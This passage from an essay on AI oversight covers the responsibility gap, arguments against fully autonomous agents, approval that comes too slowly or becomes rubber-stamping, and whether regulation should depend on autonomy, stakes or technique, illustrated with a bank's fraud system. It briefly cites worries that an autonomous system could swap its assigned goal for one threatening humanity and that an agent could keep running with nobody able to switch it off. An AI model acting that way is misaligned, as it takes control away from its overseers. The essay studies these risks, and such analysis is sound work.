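Involving suppliers is the most promising of these options, although Reed and colleagues expect foreign governments to object when British regulators impose duties on their companies. The human standard is easy to understand but doesn't account for how errors are distributed. Suppose a bank's clerks would each wrongly freeze the accounts of one in five unusual customers, and the bank's program makes the same number of mistakes. A customer who has trouble with the clerks one month will probably be fine the next, but the program may freeze the same people's accounts every time. Automated supervision gives the regulator a learning system of its own to understand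 and control.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers discussed this problem before AI agents existed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagined a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The building's owner didn't tell the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake needn't be a product flaw either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

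Matthias held that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. If nobody had enough control over the lift, it would be unjust to blame anyone. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

Matthias's argument works best for systems that keep learning during use. A manufacturer can test a frozen model exactly as customers will receive it, though it still can't inspect the model to see what it has learned. Matthias also allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

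*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the worry to AI agents, because developers, deployers and users each lack complete control and it is hard to blame any one of them. But several parties can share blame, as when investigators faulted both the operator and Uber after the Tempe crash.

Calderonio gives the most direct reply. He thinks his start-button argument also shows that the person who started the machine is responsible. In a case he takes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a commander activates an autonomous weapon, which later kills the wrong person. Calderonio argues that the commander is to blame because he could have left the weapon off and knew that a machine acting alone might make mistakes.

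This is a good reason to blame a commander who took a reckless risk. It is less convincing as a general rule, because whoever starts a system may have little say in how it works. At the bank, a clerk might launch the agent each morning as part of her job, although managers wrote its instructions and another company trained it. A person can also know that an agent may go wrong without knowing how. Calderonio says that blaming the factory's operator for everything about the unexpected car may go too far, and he claims only to narrow the gap.

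An agent may also keep running after its owner dies, or its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out. Although a person started the agent, nobody is available to explain what it is doing or to switch it off. The law can deal with this by requiring a system to have a named party for as long as it runs, much as Britain requires for self-driving cars.

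Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists or that it matters. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that technology creates one. Königs argues that pessimists must show both that gaps occur and that they are a problem. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* welcomes some gaps, arguing that certain choices are so painful that people may be better off not bearing responsibility for them.

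People disagree partly because they want different things from a responsible party. They may want someone to blame, or someone who will explain what happened, pay for it, or prevent it from happening again. Insurance can pay when nobody is at fault, and Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* addresses whether a person can take on responsibility just by declaring it. A manager could plausibly make herself answerable by promising to investigate and explain, but declaring herself guilty wouldn't make her guilty.

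Oversight is mostly about preventing problems, and people can do that without having been at fault. If a lift leaves someone waiting half an hour, its owner can add a rule that nobody waits more than five minutes, even if no one was to blame.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think the safest policy is not to build the most autonomous systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model produces. As the levels rise, the model chooses between two paths, then picks a tool and its inputs, then decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

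They reviewed research and product descriptions to assess how each level affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They mainly argue that the more control users hand over, the greater the risks to people, above all to their safety. On security, they distinguish the top level from the four below it. At the lower four levels, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can block whole kinds of action, such as contact with outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes and runs its own code, so it can do things the developers never considered.

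*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with its own assessment that higher levels of autonomy offer users more help and, if the agent is accurate, more efficiency. The paper also doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

It is unclear which agents Mitchell and colleagues would rule out. Coding agents such as Claude Code now routinely write and run programs, which puts them at the top of the scale. But they also define full autonomy as running such code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent in a sandbox has constraints. On that reading, Mitchell and colleagues are asking developers to enforce limits that the agent can't rewrite, which is much easier to defend than a ban on agents that write and run code.

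Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is excellent evidence for having a person check before an irreversible action. We can learn little about autonomy from it, because a simple program with a faulty input could raise the same alarm.

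*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* objects to AI that sets its own objectives with no responsible human overseeing it. A coding agent that runs its own script to fix a bug its user reported would not count. The most serious of the paper's twelve arguments is that a fully autonomous system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. If that is possible, oversight matters a great deal, because nobody could reverse the result.

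Several of the other arguments apply to learning systems with very little autonomy. A hiring model can be biased even if a recruiter makes every decision. The paper also cites an OECD count of AI incidents, which rose from under 100 to over 600 after early 2023, but far more people were using AI by then. It warns that people accept AI's decisions without checking them, which is a reason to doubt the remedy it proposes, because an overseer who trusts the system blindly adds very little safety.

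The paper considers the objection that people slow progress down, and replies that removing them would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That may be true, but it doesn't show that keeping people involved makes a system safer.

### When approval makes things worse

Matthias thought human supervision was sometimes impossible. One reason is that the supervisor may lack the knowledge to check the machine, as with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a rural area without a pathologist. If every such program came with an expert to check it, nobody would need the program. The other reason is speed and complexity, as when software coordinates 16 lifts across 90 floors.

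Waiting for approval can also cause the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent. A car that had to wait for approval before braking would hit the pedestrian. At the bank, suppose the fraud model flags 60 accounts an hour and a clerk needs five minutes to review each one. In an eight-hour day, the model flags 480 accounts and the clerk reviews 96, leaving 384 waiting. If nine in ten of those are fraudulent, about 346 fraudulent accounts are still active at the end of the day.

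Freezing all 480 immediately would stop the frauds but also lock out about 48 honest customers. The bank can reduce that harm by calling people straight after the freeze, starting with those whose rent is due, but it can't recover money a thief has already sent abroad. In this case it is better to act first and review soon afterwards, provided the bank has enough staff to make the calls.

People can also approve a system's actions without properly checking them. In Anthropic's experiment, fewer than one in seven testers refused an obviously dangerous command. Reed and colleagues likewise expect people who only approve an AI's suggestions to start rubber-stamping them, and they hold the organisation responsible for preventing this through training and procedures.

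This supports relying on people for oversight where they have time and information, and on automatic limits elsewhere. The 16 lifts still need an emergency brake, and someone still has to set the fraud threshold.

### Autonomy, stakes or technique

A regulator could base the amount of oversight on a system's degree of autonomy, the form and stakes of its actions, or the technique behind it. Schuett (2021) drew on all three in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. He argued that lawmakers should start from the risks they want to reduce and define a regulation's scope by the technique, application and capabilities that cause them. He advised against using the term "AI" to define the scope because it is vague and covers harmless game-playing programs along with dangerous machines.

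One of his examples is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". The capabilities he suggests include interacting physically with the environment, making decisions without human involvement, and making decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The first and third closely match physical and institutional action, and the second is a version of the intervention test.

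Schuett acknowledged that each element has weaknesses. An industrial robot and a vending machine both move things, but only the robot is likely to crush someone, so the form of an action is a poor guide to oversight unless its stakes are also considered. A technique is easy to identify, but the same technique can be used to run a game or select job applicants, and engineers may abandon it in a few years.

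Laws have since relied less on technique. The EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act listed the techniques that counted as AI, including machine learning and statistical methods. The final Act dropped that list and bases most duties on how a system is used, although it has separate rules for general-purpose models. From December 2027 at the earliest, organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Britain's rules on automated decisions depend on both autonomy and stakes, since they apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

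The three bases give quite different duties when applied to the bank. The table uses the strict specification test for autonomy, under which a system is autonomous only if nobody wrote a rule for the situation.

| At the bank | Duties by autonomy | Duties by form and stakes | Duties by technique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A written rule freezes any account used on two continents within an hour | Light | Notice, reasons and a fast appeal | None |
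| A clerk sees the fraud score and decides | Light | Notice, reasons and a fast appeal | Tests of the fraud model |
| A program freezes accounts that score 0.9 or more | Light; heavy under the intervention test | Notice, reasons and a fast appeal | Tests of the fraud model |
| An agent freezes accounts, writes to customers and moves their money | Heavy: narrow permissions, monitoring and an off switch | The same, plus approval for large transfers | Tests of both models |
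| An agent with no other tools drafts a weekly report on fraud for managers | Heavy | Occasional checks for accuracy | Tests of the language model |

The written rule is the clearest argument against basing oversight on autonomy or technique. Nothing about it is learned, so it would escape almost all oversight under either test, as Robodebt would have. Yet the customer at the till has the same problem whether a clerk, a written rule or a neural network froze her account. A regulator that looked only at autonomy would make the opposite mistake with the weekly report, putting effort into a document that managers can simply correct.

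The form and stakes of an action should therefore decide how much oversight it gets. Autonomy is more useful for deciding what kind of oversight to use. An engineer can check the written rule against every situation it covers, but the agent needs limits that work even when it does something unexpected. The technique used to build a system determines which tests are worth running. A trained model needs to be tested on unfamiliar cases and again after retraining, but these tests would reveal little about the two-continents rule.

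Using several criteria makes rules harder to apply. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, compare schemes that sort systems into AI and not AI, rank them by risk, or rate them on several dimensions. They argue that a classification should suit its purpose but also be simple and stable, and they report that organisations often can't list the AI systems they use. Starting from the actions a system can take avoids some of that difficulty, because a bank that can't say which of its programs count as AI can still find every program that can freeze an account.

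People will still disagree about how high the stakes are. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so a model that locks a customer out of her account for suspected fraud may be subject to lighter requirements than one that refuses her a loan. The exemption has some justification, since banks have to act quickly against fraud and can't warn the thief. But if the customer's wages are in the account, losing access to it may be more serious for her than being refused a loan.

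An agent's stakes depend on what it could do as well as what the bank asked it to do. Suppose an engineer gives the report-writing agent a token that can also freeze accounts, because creating a narrower one would take an extra afternoon. The report-writing agent then needs the same oversight as the agent that freezes accounts, even if it only ever writes reports.
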